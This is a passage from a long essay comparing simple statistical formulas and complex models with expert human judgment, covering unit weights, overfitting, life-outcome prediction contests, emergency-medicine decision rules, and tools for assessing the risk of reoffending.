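Random weights did about as well as models of the judges, which suggests that the models gained little from the judges' particular weights. Unit weights did better than both in every row. They beat the typical random formula because averaging many random formulas gives roughly equal weights and cancels some of the errors in their individual predictions.

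The two rows on Illinois grades cover the same 90 students, so the table contains four sets of cases. In the last row, Yntema and Torgerson calculated each shape's true value by multiplying its features in pairs and adding the products, yet a plain sum of the features correlated .97 with that value. The true value increased whenever any feature did, and a sum can approximate almost any rule of that kind.

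A small example shows why the exact weights matter so little. Suppose that two predictors and an outcome are all measured in standard deviations, and that the best weights for the predictors are 0.4 and 0.2. Dawes gives the correlation between a unit-weighted sum and the outcome as

(sum of the predictors' correlations with the outcome) / √(M + M(M − 1)r̄)

where M is the number of predictors and r̄ is their average correlation with one another. If the two predictors are uncorrelated, they correlate .4 and .2 with the outcome, and unit weights reach 0.6/√2, or .42. The best weights reach .45. If the predictors correlate .5 with each other, each one also carries some of the other's information, so their correlations with the outcome rise to .5 and .4. Unit weights then reach 0.9/√3, or .52, and the best weights reach .53.

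| Weights | Uncorrelated predictors | Predictors that correlate .5 |
|---|---|---|
| Best (0.4 and 0.2) | .45 | .53 |
| Equal | .42 | .52 |
| Reversed (0.2 and 0.4) | .36 | .49 |

Even someone who swaps the two weights loses little accuracy, because the formulas rank people in much the same order. A person who scores high on both predictors ranks high with any positive weights. The best formula and the equal-weight formula correlate .95 with each other if the predictors are uncorrelated, and .98 if the predictors correlate .5. Psychologists call this a "flat maximum" because accuracy hardly changes as the weights move away from the best ones.

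In practice nobody knows the best weights, and estimates from a small sample can be far off. With 20 past cases and uncorrelated predictors, each weight in the example would have a standard error of about 0.2, and the regression would give the weaker predictor a negative weight in almost one sample in five. On new cases, the regression's predictions would correlate about .38 with the outcome on average, below the .42 for unit weights. The regression would need a little over 40 cases, or about 20 per predictor, to match unit weights. If the predictors correlate .5, it would need about 75, because unit weights are then so close to the best ones. According to *getting more wisdom from the crowd*, Davis-Stober and colleagues derived a general result in 2010 that estimates based on equal weights vary less than those from ordinary regression.

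By Dawes's rule, regression needs 15 or 20 cases per predictor to predict new cases better than unit weights do. The results in the table fit this rule fairly well. Regression did clearly better than unit weights on the psychiatric profiles, with 861 patients and 11 scales, and worse on the Illinois grades, with 90 students and 10 predictors.

One of Dawes's formulas has no fitted weights. He thought of it when a doctor asked him whether a formula could predict how well the doctor and his wife got along. It subtracts a couple's rate of arguments from their rate of lovemaking. In data on 42 couples, all 12 unhappy couples argued more often than they had sex, but only 2 of the 30 happy couples did. The difference correlated .40 with happiness among 27 people in Oregon and .81 among 28 couples in Texas. The Texas figure may be too high because the participants rated their marriages after keeping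 count, and one of them decided to divorce after seeing the numbers.

Equal weights can also predict badly when a predictor is given the wrong sign. If the best weights in the example were 0.4 and −0.2, adding the two uncorrelated predictors instead of subtracting the second would give a correlation of .14, compared with .45 for the best weights. The right sign isn't always obvious. Goldberg's rule for psychosis subtracts two scales that measure symptoms of mental illness, because those symptoms point to neurosis.

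Useless predictors similarly weaken a sum. If one predictor correlates .5 with the outcome, adding nine worthless ones, all uncorrelated with each other and with the first, lowers the total's correlation with the outcome to .16. A sum also predicts poorly when the middle of a scale is best, as with blood pressure, unless someone first recodes the scale as distance from the healthy range.

Dawes adds that the flat maximum is less dependable when predictors are negatively correlated. Selection can produce such correlations. If a college accepts applicants with weak grades only when their test scores are strong, grades and scores will tend to be negatively correlated among its students. In the example with weights of 0.4 and 0.2, if the predictors correlated at −.8, predictions made with unit weights would correlate .19 with the outcome, compared with .27 for the best weights.

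All of these failures involve choosing and coding predictors, which Dawes assigns to human experts. He and Corrigan concluded that success depends on choosing the right variables and then adding them up.

### Random weights against professional assessors

Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, repeated the test with professional judgments of 847 candidates for management positions at two companies. Psychologists with doctorates had rated each candidate on seven qualities, such as leadership and communication, and then given an overall rating.

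Yu and Kuncel compared the overall ratings with formulas that combined the seven separate ratings. In one version, they drew a set of random positive weights and used it for every candidate. In the other, they drew new weights for each candidate, which made the weights inconsistent as well as arbitrary. They ran both versions 10,000 times and correlated the results with supervisors' ratings of job performance.

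| Sample | Psychologists | New random weights for each candidate | Same random weights for everyone | Plain sum | Regression, same cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A, 231 candidates | .17 | .09 | .18 | .19 | .25 |
| Company B, 195 candidates | .16 | .16 | .34 | .33 | .40 |
| Company B, 421 candidates | .13 | .12 | .24 | .22 | .30 |

Changing the weights from one candidate to the next cut the correlation roughly in half in every sample. Random weights that stayed the same for every candidate beat the psychologists in 77% of the runs at Company A and in all of them at Company B. The psychologists may also have seen résumés and test profiles that the formulas did not use.

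The 10,000 runs make the result look more certain than it is, because every run used the same candidates and changed only the weights. With 231 candidates, each correlation has a margin of error of about .13, so Company A shows no clear difference between the psychologists and the formulas. The gaps at Company B are more convincing because they are larger and appear in both samples. But selective hiring could again have lowered the psychologists' correlation more than the formulas'.

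Small differences between the formulas mean little here. Yu and Kuncel report that at Company B, consistent random weights predicted slightly better on average than the plain sum, but also that the sum predicted better in about two thirds of the runs. Those two results are hard to reconcile.

The psychologists at Company B may have weighed the qualities sensibly most of the time, even though they predicted about as well as inconsistent weights did. Yu and Kuncel did not make each candidate's weights add up to the same total, so a candidate could score higher than someone with identical ratings just by drawing larger weights. A psychologist who pays more attention to leadership in one candidate and to communication in another is unlikely to make errors that large. The psychologists may have lost accuracy in other ways, for example by giving too much importance to a striking detail.

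### Whether people overfit

A regression on too few cases overfits, meaning that it fits chance patterns as if they were real. The economist Colin Camerer (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Behavioral Economics*, suggests that people make the same mistake and are "born to overfit." A statistician can reduce overfitting by limiting the number of predictors in a formula, but people dislike ignoring information in front of them, such as a letter of recommendation. Camerer has never persuaded an admissions committee at either of his two universities to calculate a statistical rating, even to screen out hopeless applications.

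Overfitting could also keep people from learning from their errors. Camerer imagines an admissions director who believes that students who play music do well in college. The director admits a punk drummer, who drops out. The director should then give music a little less weight, but instead decides that the rule holds for every instrument except drums. A second director with the same experience decides that it holds for all music except punk. Both directors now have a rule that fits every case they have seen, and both feel more confident, but they will agree with each other less often.

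Camerer also applies the idea to Oskamp's experiment, in which judges became much more confident but hardly more accurate as they read more about Joseph Kidd. Similarly, adding more and more predictors to a formula always improves its fit to the old cases, but its accuracy on new ones stalls and eventually falls.

The comparison is loose, because Oskamp's judges never learned any correct answers and so had no old cases to fit. They may have found a longer story more convincing. Camerer calls his ideas "highly speculative" and proposes testing them by deliberately overfitting formulas and checking whether the errors resemble human ones.

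From the few studies with suitable data, Camerer estimated that only about 40% of the variation that a linear model of a judge leaves unexplained is random, compared with about 60% in the previous section's rough estimate. The rest is stable, so judges seem to follow complicated rules of their own. Overfitted rules would have no value for prediction, but in a 1990 study of managers who forecast product sales and coupon use, the part of their forecasts that a model missed correlated about .30 with the outcomes. Overfitting may explain some of what experts add to a simple rule, but at least these managers were also adding real knowledge.

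### Rules that use one reason

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues have a more favorable view of human judgment. They study "fast and frugal" rules, which ignore most of the available information. One such rule, take-the-best, compares two options by their most valid cue and moves to the next cue only if the options tie. A manager choosing between two applicants might first check whether each has done the job before. If only one has, the manager hires that person without checking anything else. If both have, the manager checks a second fact, such as whether they passed a skills test.

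With three yes-or-no cues, take-the-best always makes the same choice as a sum with weights of 4, 2 and 1, because the later cues combined can never outweigh an earlier one. It is therefore equivalent to a linear formula, at the opposite extreme from unit weights. A flat maximum helps explain why both can do well on the same problem. Take-the-best also requires estimating only the order of the cues, which leaves less room for overfitting than estimating a full set of weights.

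Libby's bankruptcy study is a good example of a single piece of information predicting well. According to Dawes, the ratio of a firm's assets to its liabilities alone correctly classified 48 of the 60 firms, or 80%. The loan officers, who had five ratios, averaged 74%, and only 9 of the 43 did better than the single ratio. But Dawes already knew which firms had failed when he reported this, and the best of five ratios on known cases tends to look somewhat more accurate than it is.

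*Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* (2004), an online notebook with later updates, asks why people judge well in Gigerenzer's experiments but poorly in Meehl's studies. It offers three possible answers without choosing among them. The studies of clinicians may be too artificial, everyday heuristics may fail in clinical work, or clinicians may do about as well as a human brain can with limited time and information, even though a computer can do better.

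Distinguishing the rule from the person using it resolves part of the conflict. Take-the-best is a mechanical rule in Meehl's sense, so its success is evidence for simple rules. That success supports human judgment only to the extent that people follow such rules consistently, and Camerer's admissions directors do not, because they keep adding exceptions.

### Complex models of people's lives

Simple formulas would have much less appeal if complex ones predicted far better. In 2017, a contest called the Fragile Families Challenge tested whether they do, using data on children born in large American cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the results. Researchers had 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, from the child's birth to age 9, and had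 to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's grades, whether the family had been evicted and whether it was short of money for basic needs.

The 160 teams, many of which used machine learning, saw the outcomes for half of the families. The organizers tested the predictions on families whose outcomes no team had seen. They measured accuracy by R², the share of squared error that a model removes compared with predicting the average for everyone. The best models reached an R² of about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. These are equivalent to correlations of roughly .45 and .22, and the lower correlation is no better than that of the three-fact formula for Pennsylvania parolees.

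The organizers also had an expert choose four predictors for an ordinary regression: the mother's race, education and marital status at the birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it. The best of the 160 entries were only somewhat more accurate than this regression. The teams' predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, and all the teams made large errors on the same few families.

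An R² of 0.05 can understate how useful a model is, especially for a rare outcome. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach for quantifying* notes that only 6% of the families in the training data had been evicted, compared with 21% in which a parent had been laid off, and that this makes R² hard to compare across outcomes. Suppose a model identified a tenth of families as having a 24% risk of eviction and the rest as having a 4% risk. Its R² would be only about 0.06, but a housing charity would find it very helpful. The low values show that nobody could predict a particular family's outcome, but a model with a low R² could still produce a useful list of families at higher risk.

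To check whether the six outcomes were an unlucky choice, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, predicted 484 outcomes from the same study, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03. They also ran a regression for each outcome on the single predictor most closely related to it. The complex procedure's median gain over this regression was 0.01, and the regression did better for 31% of the outcomes. Even among the most predictable tenth of outcomes, where the median R² was 0.35, the median gain was only 0.06.

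One of the complex model's largest gains over a one-predictor regression was for height at age 15. The regression used the child's sex, the best single predictor, and had an R² of 0.33, compared with 0.62 for the complex model. When Cantrell and colleagues added the child's height percentile at age 9, the regression also reached 0.62. The complex model had done better because it included an obvious predictor that the regression lacked and that a person could have supplied.

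These results come from 2,121 families, half of the sample, and complex models usually need more data than that. A contest in the Netherlands offered more data. In *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register*, Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026) asked researchers to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child in the next three years. Some teams used government records on the whole population, which gave them about 4 million people to train on. Others used a survey, which gave them fewer than 1,000.

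Sivak and colleagues scored the models by F1, which combines the share of predicted births that happened with the share of actual births that the model predicted. A perfect score is 1. On the government records, an ensemble of decision trees, an established method, scored highest, at 0.59. A large language model and another neural network designed to process people's life histories as sequences each scored 0.57. Accuracy hardly improved once the training data covered more than about 100,000 people.

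The best model using the survey data scored 0.76. A regression on one variable, people's own statements about whether and when they intended to have children, scored 0.64, and only 38% of the entries beat it. The government records did not include these intentions. Asking a thousand people one good question was more useful for prediction than having detailed records on 4 million, which supports Dawes's view that choosing the right predictors matters most.

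Sivak and colleagues also report that the winning models scored three times as high on F1 as regressions on basic facts such as age, partnership and existing children. But the regressions scored only 0.25 on the survey and 0.19 on the records, while predicting a birth for everyone would have scored about 0.36 and 0.26. The regressions probably predicted too few births to do well on F1, so the threefold gap exaggerates what the complex models added.

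None of these contests included human judges, and their results may not apply to other kinds of data. Cantrell and colleagues expect that flexible models could gain more from large government records than from surveys, which social scientists design to measure the important things directly. They did not test the newest methods, such as models pretrained on many different tables of data, and they call the performance of such models on this task an open question.

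The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) suggests that lives may simply be hard to predict six years ahead, since machine learning works best when the future resembles the past. In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024), Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 families from a long-running study to look for the reasons. Cantrell and colleagues draw on that work to explain that a longer interval gives small differences between people more time to grow and leaves more room for important events nobody foresaw.

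Sivak and colleagues estimated how much chance limits predictions of births. They simulated people whose probability of having a child depended only on their age, partnership and intentions. When they conceived, whether the pregnancy lasted and whether contraception failed were left to chance. A model given all three facts about each person scored between 0.86 and 0.94 on the simulated survey. Models predicting real births scored 0.76, well below that range, so better survey questions or methods might still help, unless other kinds of luck explain the gap.

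A dean rejected a formula for graduate admissions, although it correlated about .4 with later success and the committee's judgments about .2. The dean told Dawes that "twice nothing is nothing". Dawes replied that the dean was assuming that the 84% of the variation the formula left unexplained was predictable at all.

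## Diagnostic rules compared with doctors

The strongest evidence against formulas comes from medicine, especially from emergency departments. Researchers have developed "clinical prediction rules" to help doctors there decide whether someone with chest pain or a twisted ankle needs a scan. A typical rule adds up a few symptoms and signs to separate patients who need further tests from those who don't. In *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules*, Sanders, Doust and Glasziou (2015) found 31 studies in which doctors and a rule assessed the same patients. The studies covered 25 rules and 13 conditions, including strep throat and malaria.

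Sanders and colleagues accepted a rule only if researchers had derived it statistically and then tested it on patients from a different time or place. An objective test also had to establish who had the disease. In 36 of the 46 comparisons, the rule and the doctors missed a similar share of diagnoses. The rule missed fewer in 2 and more in 8. In both comparisons where the rule missed fewer, it also raised more false alarms. One rule for blood clots in the lung missed more diagnoses than the doctors and also spared fewer patients further testing.

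"Similar" means that the difference was not statistically significant, so small studies could easily fall into this category. In a study of 310 adults with sore throats, a rule caught all 15 strep infections and the doctors caught 8, with about 100 false alarms each. In a study with 21 cases of pneumonia, the doctors caught 18 and four different rules caught between 13 and 16, though three of the rules raised fewer false alarms. These results were all classed as similar. The 36 results in this category therefore probably include some real differences, some favoring the rules and others favoring the doctors.

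### Missed cases and false alarms

A 2005 study by Runyon and colleagues shows how hard it can be to tell whether doctors or rules predict better. They studied pulmonary embolism, a clot that blocks an artery in the lung. It can be fatal, but its usual symptoms, such as breathlessness and chest pain, have many other causes. According to Washington University's *Critical Review Form* (2018), about 140 clinicians at a North Carolina medical center, most of them trainee doctors, examined the patients. Before seeing any test results, they put each patient's risk of embolism below 15%, between 15% and 40%, or above 40%. The researchers compared these estimates with two rules, the Wells score and the Charlotte rule, and followed the patients for 45 days.

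Of the 2,477 patients, 144 had an embolism. The table converts Sanders and colleagues' results to numbers per 1,000 patients, of whom 58 would have an embolism. A patient counts as cleared if the doctor put the risk below 15% or the rule classed the patient as low-risk.

| Method | Embolisms caught | Embolisms missed | False alarms | Patients cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 40 | 18 | 264 | 696 |
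| Wells score | 36 | 22 | 235 | 729 |
| Charlotte rule | 21 | 37 | 104 | 875 |

The doctors caught 4 more embolisms than the Wells score but raised 29 more false alarms. They caught 19 more than the Charlotte rule, with 160 more false alarms. In both comparisons, that is seven or eight extra false alarms for each additional embolism caught. Many hospitals would accept that, since a false alarm usually means an unnecessary scan and a missed embolism can be fatal.

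The hit rate gives the opposite ranking. The doctors were right about 72% of the time, the Wells score 74% and the Charlotte rule 86%. The Charlotte rule would be a clear winner by the standard that Grove and colleagues used in their meta-analysis, even though predicting that nobody has an embolism would be right more often, 94% of the time.

Sanders and colleagues think most such differences come from the threshold, the level of risk at which a doctor or a rule calls for more tests. A lower threshold catches more disease but raises more false alarms. A rough calculation supports their view in this case. Suppose the doctors' sense of risk follows one bell curve among patients with an embolism and another, equally wide, among those without. If the doctors had raised their threshold until they had only 104 false alarms, they would have caught about 26 embolisms, compared with 21 for the Charlotte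 rule. So the threshold accounts for most of the gap between the doctors' 40 and the rule's 21, and the rest could be chance.

None of the three methods was safe enough to use alone. Even among the patients the doctors cleared, 2.6% had an embolism, above the 1% that Washington University gives as the accepted level for stopping tests. The study may have favored the Charlotte rule, because the rule came from the same medical center and was already part of the center's procedure for deciding whom to scan.

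The clinicians' judgments were fairly consistent. When clinicians independently assessed 154 of the patients, their agreement was 0.60 for their own estimates, 0.47 for the Wells score and 0.85 for the Charlotte rule, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The two rules fell short of 1 because clinicians did not always enter the same data. One item in the Wells score is also a matter of opinion. Medson, Yu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Comparing ‘clinical hunch’ against clinical decision support systems* that a patient gets three points if the clinician thinks embolism is at least as likely as any other diagnosis. The score therefore depends partly on the clinical judgment it is being compared with.

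### How often researchers make the comparison

Schriger, Elder and Cooper (2017), in *Structured Clinical Decision Aids Are Seldom Compared With Subjective Physician Judgment*, searched 18 years of *Annals of Emergency Medicine* and found 171 articles that evaluated a decision aid. In 131 of them, the researchers collected new data and could have asked doctors for their own judgments, but only 15 compared the aid with doctors' judgments. Schriger and colleagues found 6 more comparisons in other publications. The aid outperformed the doctors in 2 of the 21 comparisons.

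ACEP Now (2018), a magazine for emergency physicians, reports that 6 of the other aids did clearly worse than doctors and the remaining 13 did about equally well. Morgenstern (2023), in *Clinical decision rules are ruining medicine*, gives the same counts for aids that did better or worse than doctors but describes only 46% of the results as equal or mixed, which leaves about three studies unaccounted for. In both accounts, the aids did worse than doctors three times as often as they did better.

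But many of these aids were not formulas. Schriger and colleagues included single laboratory tests and scans, and only 6 of the 15 comparisons in the journal involved a formal decision instrument. The result is stronger evidence that researchers rarely compare their aids with doctors than that formulas perform worse when they do.

The Canadian C-Spine Rule, one of the two winning aids, helps doctors decide who needs a neck scan or X-ray after an injury. According to Morgenstern, it caught every serious injury and cleared 44% of uninjured patients. The doctors caught 92% of serious injuries and cleared 54% of uninjured patients, assuming they would skip imaging whenever they put the risk below 5%. Morgenstern points out that many doctors would order a scan at a much lower risk, so this assumption may make them look less safe than they are.

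### Why the results differ from the general meta-analyses

Of these explanations, the threshold has the most direct evidence, because some researchers tried several cutoffs on the same patients. In a study of 607 people with suspected embolism, doctors caught 54% of the embolisms and raised false alarms for 24% of the other patients. With a low cutoff, the Wells score caught 79% and raised false alarms for 43%. With a higher cutoff, it caught 59% and raised false alarms for 22%, close to the doctors' results. Some rules are designed to miss very few cases, even if that means clearing far fewer patients. In a study of 8,138 patients, one such rule, PERC, caught 96% of embolisms and cleared 24% of patients, while doctors caught 71% and cleared 67%.

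Differences in threshold have little effect on a comparison when the doctors and the rule clear nearly the same share of patients. Sanders and colleagues list 41 comparisons with doctors who had not seen the rule's answer, and in 12 of these the shares were within five percentage points. The rule missed a smaller share of diagnoses in 6 of the 12, and the doctors did in the other 6. Twelve comparisons are not many, and some of the differences are tiny, but the results suggest that doctors and rules are about equally accurate when their thresholds are similar, whereas formulas have a modest lead in most other fields.

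Scoring two kinds of error instead of a single hit rate also doesn't explain why the rules fail to outperform doctors. Scoring by hit rate favors the Charlotte rule but penalizes every rule that accepts false alarms for the sake of safety. If we rescore all 46 comparisons by hit rate and use Grove and colleagues' cutoff for a clear win, the rules win only 7 or 8 and the doctors win 17.

A more promising explanation is that the doctors had better information, since they had examined the patients. The economists Manski and Sheshinski (2023), in *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality*, note that doctors commonly see facts about a patient that a guideline leaves out. Doctors would do better without the guideline if they used those facts perfectly, but might not if they used them badly. In other fields, experts with extra information have rarely beaten formulas,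 so what doctors learn from examining patients may be unusually valuable. Researchers could test this by asking other doctors to judge the same patients from the rule's items alone. Sanders and colleagues' review can't settle the question because it included only assessments of actual patients.

In 33 of the 46 comparisons, the doctors also had the help of a structured form for recording their findings. Sanders and colleagues cite a study in which such forms improved the diagnosis of appendicitis. Like a rule, a form reminds doctors what to look for. Doctors may therefore do somewhat worse on an ordinary shift than they did in these studies.

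Diagnostic rules do worse when tested on new patients. Morgenstern cites the San Francisco Syncope Rule, which predicts serious problems in people who have fainted. It caught 96% to 98% of these cases in the original research, about 90% in three later studies and 74% in another. Some of the older comparisons in psychology didn't test formulas on new cases. But Sarbin's formula for college grades and Dawes's for graduate students were tested on new cases and did at least as well as the experts, so the missing tests can't be the whole explanation.

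Morgenstern also suspects that doctors have absorbed the best rules. The Ottawa ankle rule, which identifies injuries that need an X-ray, is now so familiar that its items are probably part of every emergency doctor's judgment. This is plausible, but testing it would mean repeating the old comparisons with today's doctors. Morgenstern argues less convincingly that rules will almost always be worse than doctors' full judgment, because researchers often start building a rule by asking doctors which signs matter and then drop some of them. Goldberg's models of clinicians also discarded part of the clinicians' judgment, yet they predicted slightly better than the clinicians did.

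How researchers asked for the doctors' opinions also mattered. In two studies of ankle injuries, doctors seemed much more selective than the Ottawa rule. But in one of them, the doctors probably knew that every patient would get an X-ray anyway, so they risked nothing by saying that a patient didn't need one. In a French randomized trial that Sanders and colleagues cite, doctors who made the actual decision ordered X-rays for 99.6% of patients, compared with 79% under the rule. The rule avoided many X-rays in that setting, which a study of stated opinions would not have shown.

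Sanders and colleagues judged 27 of the 31 studies to have a high or unclear risk of bias in at least two respects. Researchers often calculated the rule's answer afterward from the records, and it was usually unclear whether they already knew who had the disease. Knowing this would tend to favor the rule, so better studies might make the rules look worse. But the structured forms and the opinions about X-rays, which had no consequences, favor the doctors. Nobody has measured the size of any of these effects.

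### More recent comparisons

Some newer studies report the AUC, which does not depend on a threshold. In *Early Physician Gestalt Versus Usual Screening Tools for the Prediction of Sepsis* (2024), Knack, Scott and colleagues asked emergency doctors to rate the likelihood of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in critically ill patients. The University of Maryland School of Medicine reports that the doctors' ratings 15 minutes after arrival had an AUC of 0.90, higher than any of the screening scores. However, the researchers judged accuracy against the hospital's discharge diagnosis, which the first doctor's opinion may have influenced.

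In *Clinical Gestalt to Predict Bacterial Infection and Mortality in Emergency Department Patients*, Espejo, Nieves-Ortega and colleagues (2025) asked doctors at a Swiss hospital how likely it was that each of 444 patients had a bacterial infection. When laboratory tests were inconclusive, experts who had not seen the doctors' ratings made the final diagnosis. The doctors' AUC was 0.87, compared with 0.65 for the National Early Warning Score. But that is a general-purpose score based on abnormal vital signs, which a virus can also cause, so the comparison doesn't show whether the doctors would have beaten a formula designed to detect bacterial infection.

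Doctors also did well with head injuries in children. Babl, Oakley and colleagues (2018), in *Accuracy of Clinician Practice Compared With Three Head Injury Decision Rules*, followed 18,913 children with mild injuries at hospitals in Australia and New Zealand. The doctors scanned only 8.3% of them, including 158 of the 160 with a serious brain injury. The best of the three rules, PECARN, would have identified 159, and the other two 147 and 148. But doctors often discover brain injuries through scans, so their choices about which children to scan may have affected which injuries the researchers could count.

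Whether a rule helps depends on what the local doctors already do. Morgenstern describes a hospital where doctors scanned 21% of children with head injuries before adopting the PECARN rule and 15% afterwards. At an Italian hospital, the rate rose from 7.3% to 8.4% after the rule was adopted, a difference that could be due to chance.

Some evidence is less favorable to doctors. *Clinician Gestalt Estimate of Pretest Probability for Acute Coronary Syndrome* (Kline and Stubblefield, 2013) studied 840 emergency patients with chest pain or breathlessness. *Utility of the History and Physical Examination* reports that the clinicians' AUC for acute coronary syndrome (a heart attack or a threatened one) was only 0.64. The study excluded patients with obvious signs of a heart attack, which made the task harder. Only 23 patients had the condition, so the true AUC could be anywhere from about 0.5 to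 0.8.

Emergency doctors also seem to have missed many embolisms in patients with COVID-19. *Systematic screening versus clinical gestalt in the diagnosis of pulmonary embolism* describes a department where doctors relying on their own judgment scanned 22 of 289 patients and found 3 embolisms. After the department adopted a rule, staff scanned 333 of 574 patients and found 47. About 14% of scans showed an embolism in both periods. Doctors who scan only the 8% of patients they most suspect should find embolisms in a much larger share of scans than a rule that selects more than half of patients. However, the doctors' rate is very uncertain because it rests on only 22 scans, and the two groups of patients came at different times. The doctors also had little experience with the new disease, which may have put them at a disadvantage.

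Medson and colleagues likewise found that 15% of the lung scans doctors ordered on a "hunch" revealed an embolism, compared with 18% to 26% of those that four rules would have supported. This is weaker evidence, partly because three of the four rules used a D-dimer test, a blood test that helps exclude clots. The study classed a scan as a hunch if the records mentioned no rule and the patient had not had that test, so part of the rules' advantage may come from the extra information. The study also included only patients who had a scan, so it missed any embolisms in people whom doctors sent home without one.

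### Predicting death and suicide

Predicting what will happen to a patient is a different task from diagnosis. In intensive care, whether doctors or the APACHE score predicted better depended on the version of the score. A specialist did better than APACHE-II, but APACHE-III did better than doctors. Espejo and colleagues also asked the Swiss doctors whether each patient had a more than 50% chance of dying within 30 days. Of the 82 patients for whom the doctors said yes, 16 died, compared with 12 of the roughly 350 for whom they said no.

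The doctors picked out a group with about six times the risk of the other patients, but they greatly overestimated that risk. Only about 20% of the patients they expected to die did so. A formula could correct the overestimate by replacing their estimate of "more than 50%" with the death rate in past cases.

Suicide is much harder to predict because it is rare. *Meta-analysis of the strength of exploratory suicide prediction models* (Corke, Mullin and colleagues, 2021) combined 102 sets of predictions covering about 20 million people. The odds of suicide in the high-risk group were 4.7 times the odds among everyone else for clinical judgment and 11.6 times for machine learning, but the estimates were so uncertain that the difference between the methods could be due to chance.

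The machine-learning figure is also probably too high. Corke and colleagues included only models tested on the same data they were built on, an advantage clinicians don't have. Some of the machine-learning studies counted visits instead of people, which could give extra weight to patients who came often before they died. The clinicians and the models also mostly judged different patients, so this is not a direct comparison like those in Sanders and colleagues' review. Among models that did not use machine learning, those with two or three risk factors did as well as those with more.

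On average, the methods placed 44% of the people who died by suicide in the high-risk group, along with 16% of everyone else. Suppose 100 of 10,000 patients will die by suicide. The high-risk group would contain 44 of them and 1,584 others, so about 2.7% of its members would die by suicide. Corke and colleagues found almost the same figure, 2.8%, in studies that followed groups of people over time.

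If the two odds ratios were accurate and both methods identified the same 44 of the 100 people who died by suicide, about 3% of the clinicians' high-risk group would die by suicide, compared with 6.5% of the machine-learning high-risk group. That improvement could be useful for deciding whom to offer cheap and harmless help. But more than nine in ten of the warnings would still be false alarms, and 56 of the 100 suicides would occur among patients classed as lower-risk. Corke and colleagues therefore advise clinicians to treat whatever risk factors they can, regardless of a patient's risk category.

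## Predicting reoffending: risk tools, professionals and laypeople

Psychiatrists who predict violence also raise many false alarms, and this badly damaged their reputation in the 1980s. The psychologist John Monahan reviewed the five available studies in 1981 and estimated that clinicians' predictions of violence were right at most a third of the time.

In *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983), the American Psychiatric Association argued that psychiatrists should not testify about a defendant's long-term dangerousness. The US Supreme Court rejected the argument, saying it might as well try to "disinvent the wheel". In 2011, the Court declined to hear an appeal in a Texas death penalty case in which a psychiatrist had called the defendant, whom the psychiatrist had not met for 18 years, a high risk. Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues (2021) describe both cases in *Do Structured Risk Assessments Predict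 Violent, Any, and Sexual Offending*.

### Release decisions as stand-ins for predictions

Many early studies did not record any predictions. Researchers inferred them from release decisions, assuming that courts and hospitals considered the people they released safe and the others dangerous. But a judge may also release someone because the crime was minor or the jail is full. Viljoen and colleagues examined 46 studies of professional judgment, covering 11,174 people, and found that only 15 had used an explicit risk rating. Nineteen relied on legal decisions, and 12 used other substitutes, such as a general prognosis.

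Some of these substitutes could make accurate judgments look wrong. In six studies, the "prediction" was a decision to commit someone to a psychiatric hospital as a danger to others. Three of those studies counted violent acts in the hospital over a week or less. Staff who think a patient is dangerous will try to prevent an attack, and if they succeed, the study counts their prediction as wrong.

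A 1993 study by Charles Lidz and colleagues, which Viljoen and colleagues call rigorous, found that clinicians' judgments of psychiatric patients were better than Monahan's estimate had suggested. The same team later compared clinicians' ratings of 784 patients, made on a five-point scale, with a six-item statistical model that included past violence. The researchers followed the patients for six months and also asked people who knew them about violence, since official records omit much of it. The model still predicted better than the clinicians.

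In 1994 Douglas Mossman used the AUC to reanalyze earlier studies. Clinicians averaged 0.67, modestly better than chance. Statistical models averaged 0.89 on the cases researchers had used to build them, but only 0.71 on new cases. Most of their apparent lead over clinicians therefore came from overfitting.

A clinician with an AUC of 0.67 can be wrong twice as often as right when judging patients dangerous. *Evidence-based sentencing and scientific evidence* explains that the old clinical predictions lost credibility because of false positives, people whom psychiatrists considered dangerous but who did nothing violent. Suppose 20 of 100 patients will be violent, and a clinician with an AUC of 0.67 names the 20 who seem most dangerous. If the clinician's impressions follow bell curves of equal width among violent and nonviolent patients, about 7 of the 20 will be violent. The clinician is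 wrong about the other 13, but a random choice would have found only about 4 violent patients.

### Comparing tools and professionals on the same people

By 2010 researchers had developed more than 400 tools for assessing the risk of violence or offending, and most American pretrial agencies used one. The belief that these tools beat professional judgment rested largely on nine reviews, six of them meta-analyses. Viljoen and colleagues found that none of the nine had directly compared the tools with professionals' judgment.

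Two of the meta-analyses, by Grove and colleagues and by Ægisdóttir and colleagues, compared formulas with human judgment on the same cases. But these formulas were statistical models researchers had built for their studies, not tools that anyone used in practice, and each meta-analysis included at most 10 studies on offending. The other four took the accuracy of judgment from one set of studies and the accuracy of tools or models from another, so a gap between the two could come from differences in the people studied or in how long researchers followed them.

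The underlying studies were also weak. About two thirds dated from the 1980s or earlier, and Viljoen and colleagues rated 41 of the 46 (89%) as having a high risk of bias. Most of the flaws they describe, including treating release decisions as predictions and testing models on the cases used to build them, would favor the formulas. Professionals also usually made their judgments at work, where they could act to prevent the violence they expected, while researchers scored the tools only for the study. But four studies gave clinicians the results of psychological tests, which may have helped them.

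Viljoen and colleagues still expected the tools to be more accurate, and they tested this in a new meta-analysis whose methods they registered in advance. *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues, 2025) included only studies that directly compared a tool with unaided judgment, 31 in all, with 169 effect sizes and 45,673 judgments of risk. The tools' total scores predicted violent, sexual and general offending significantly better than the professionals did. The tools remained more accurate after the researchers allowed for risk of bias, and across different populations, settings and ways of measuring the outcome.

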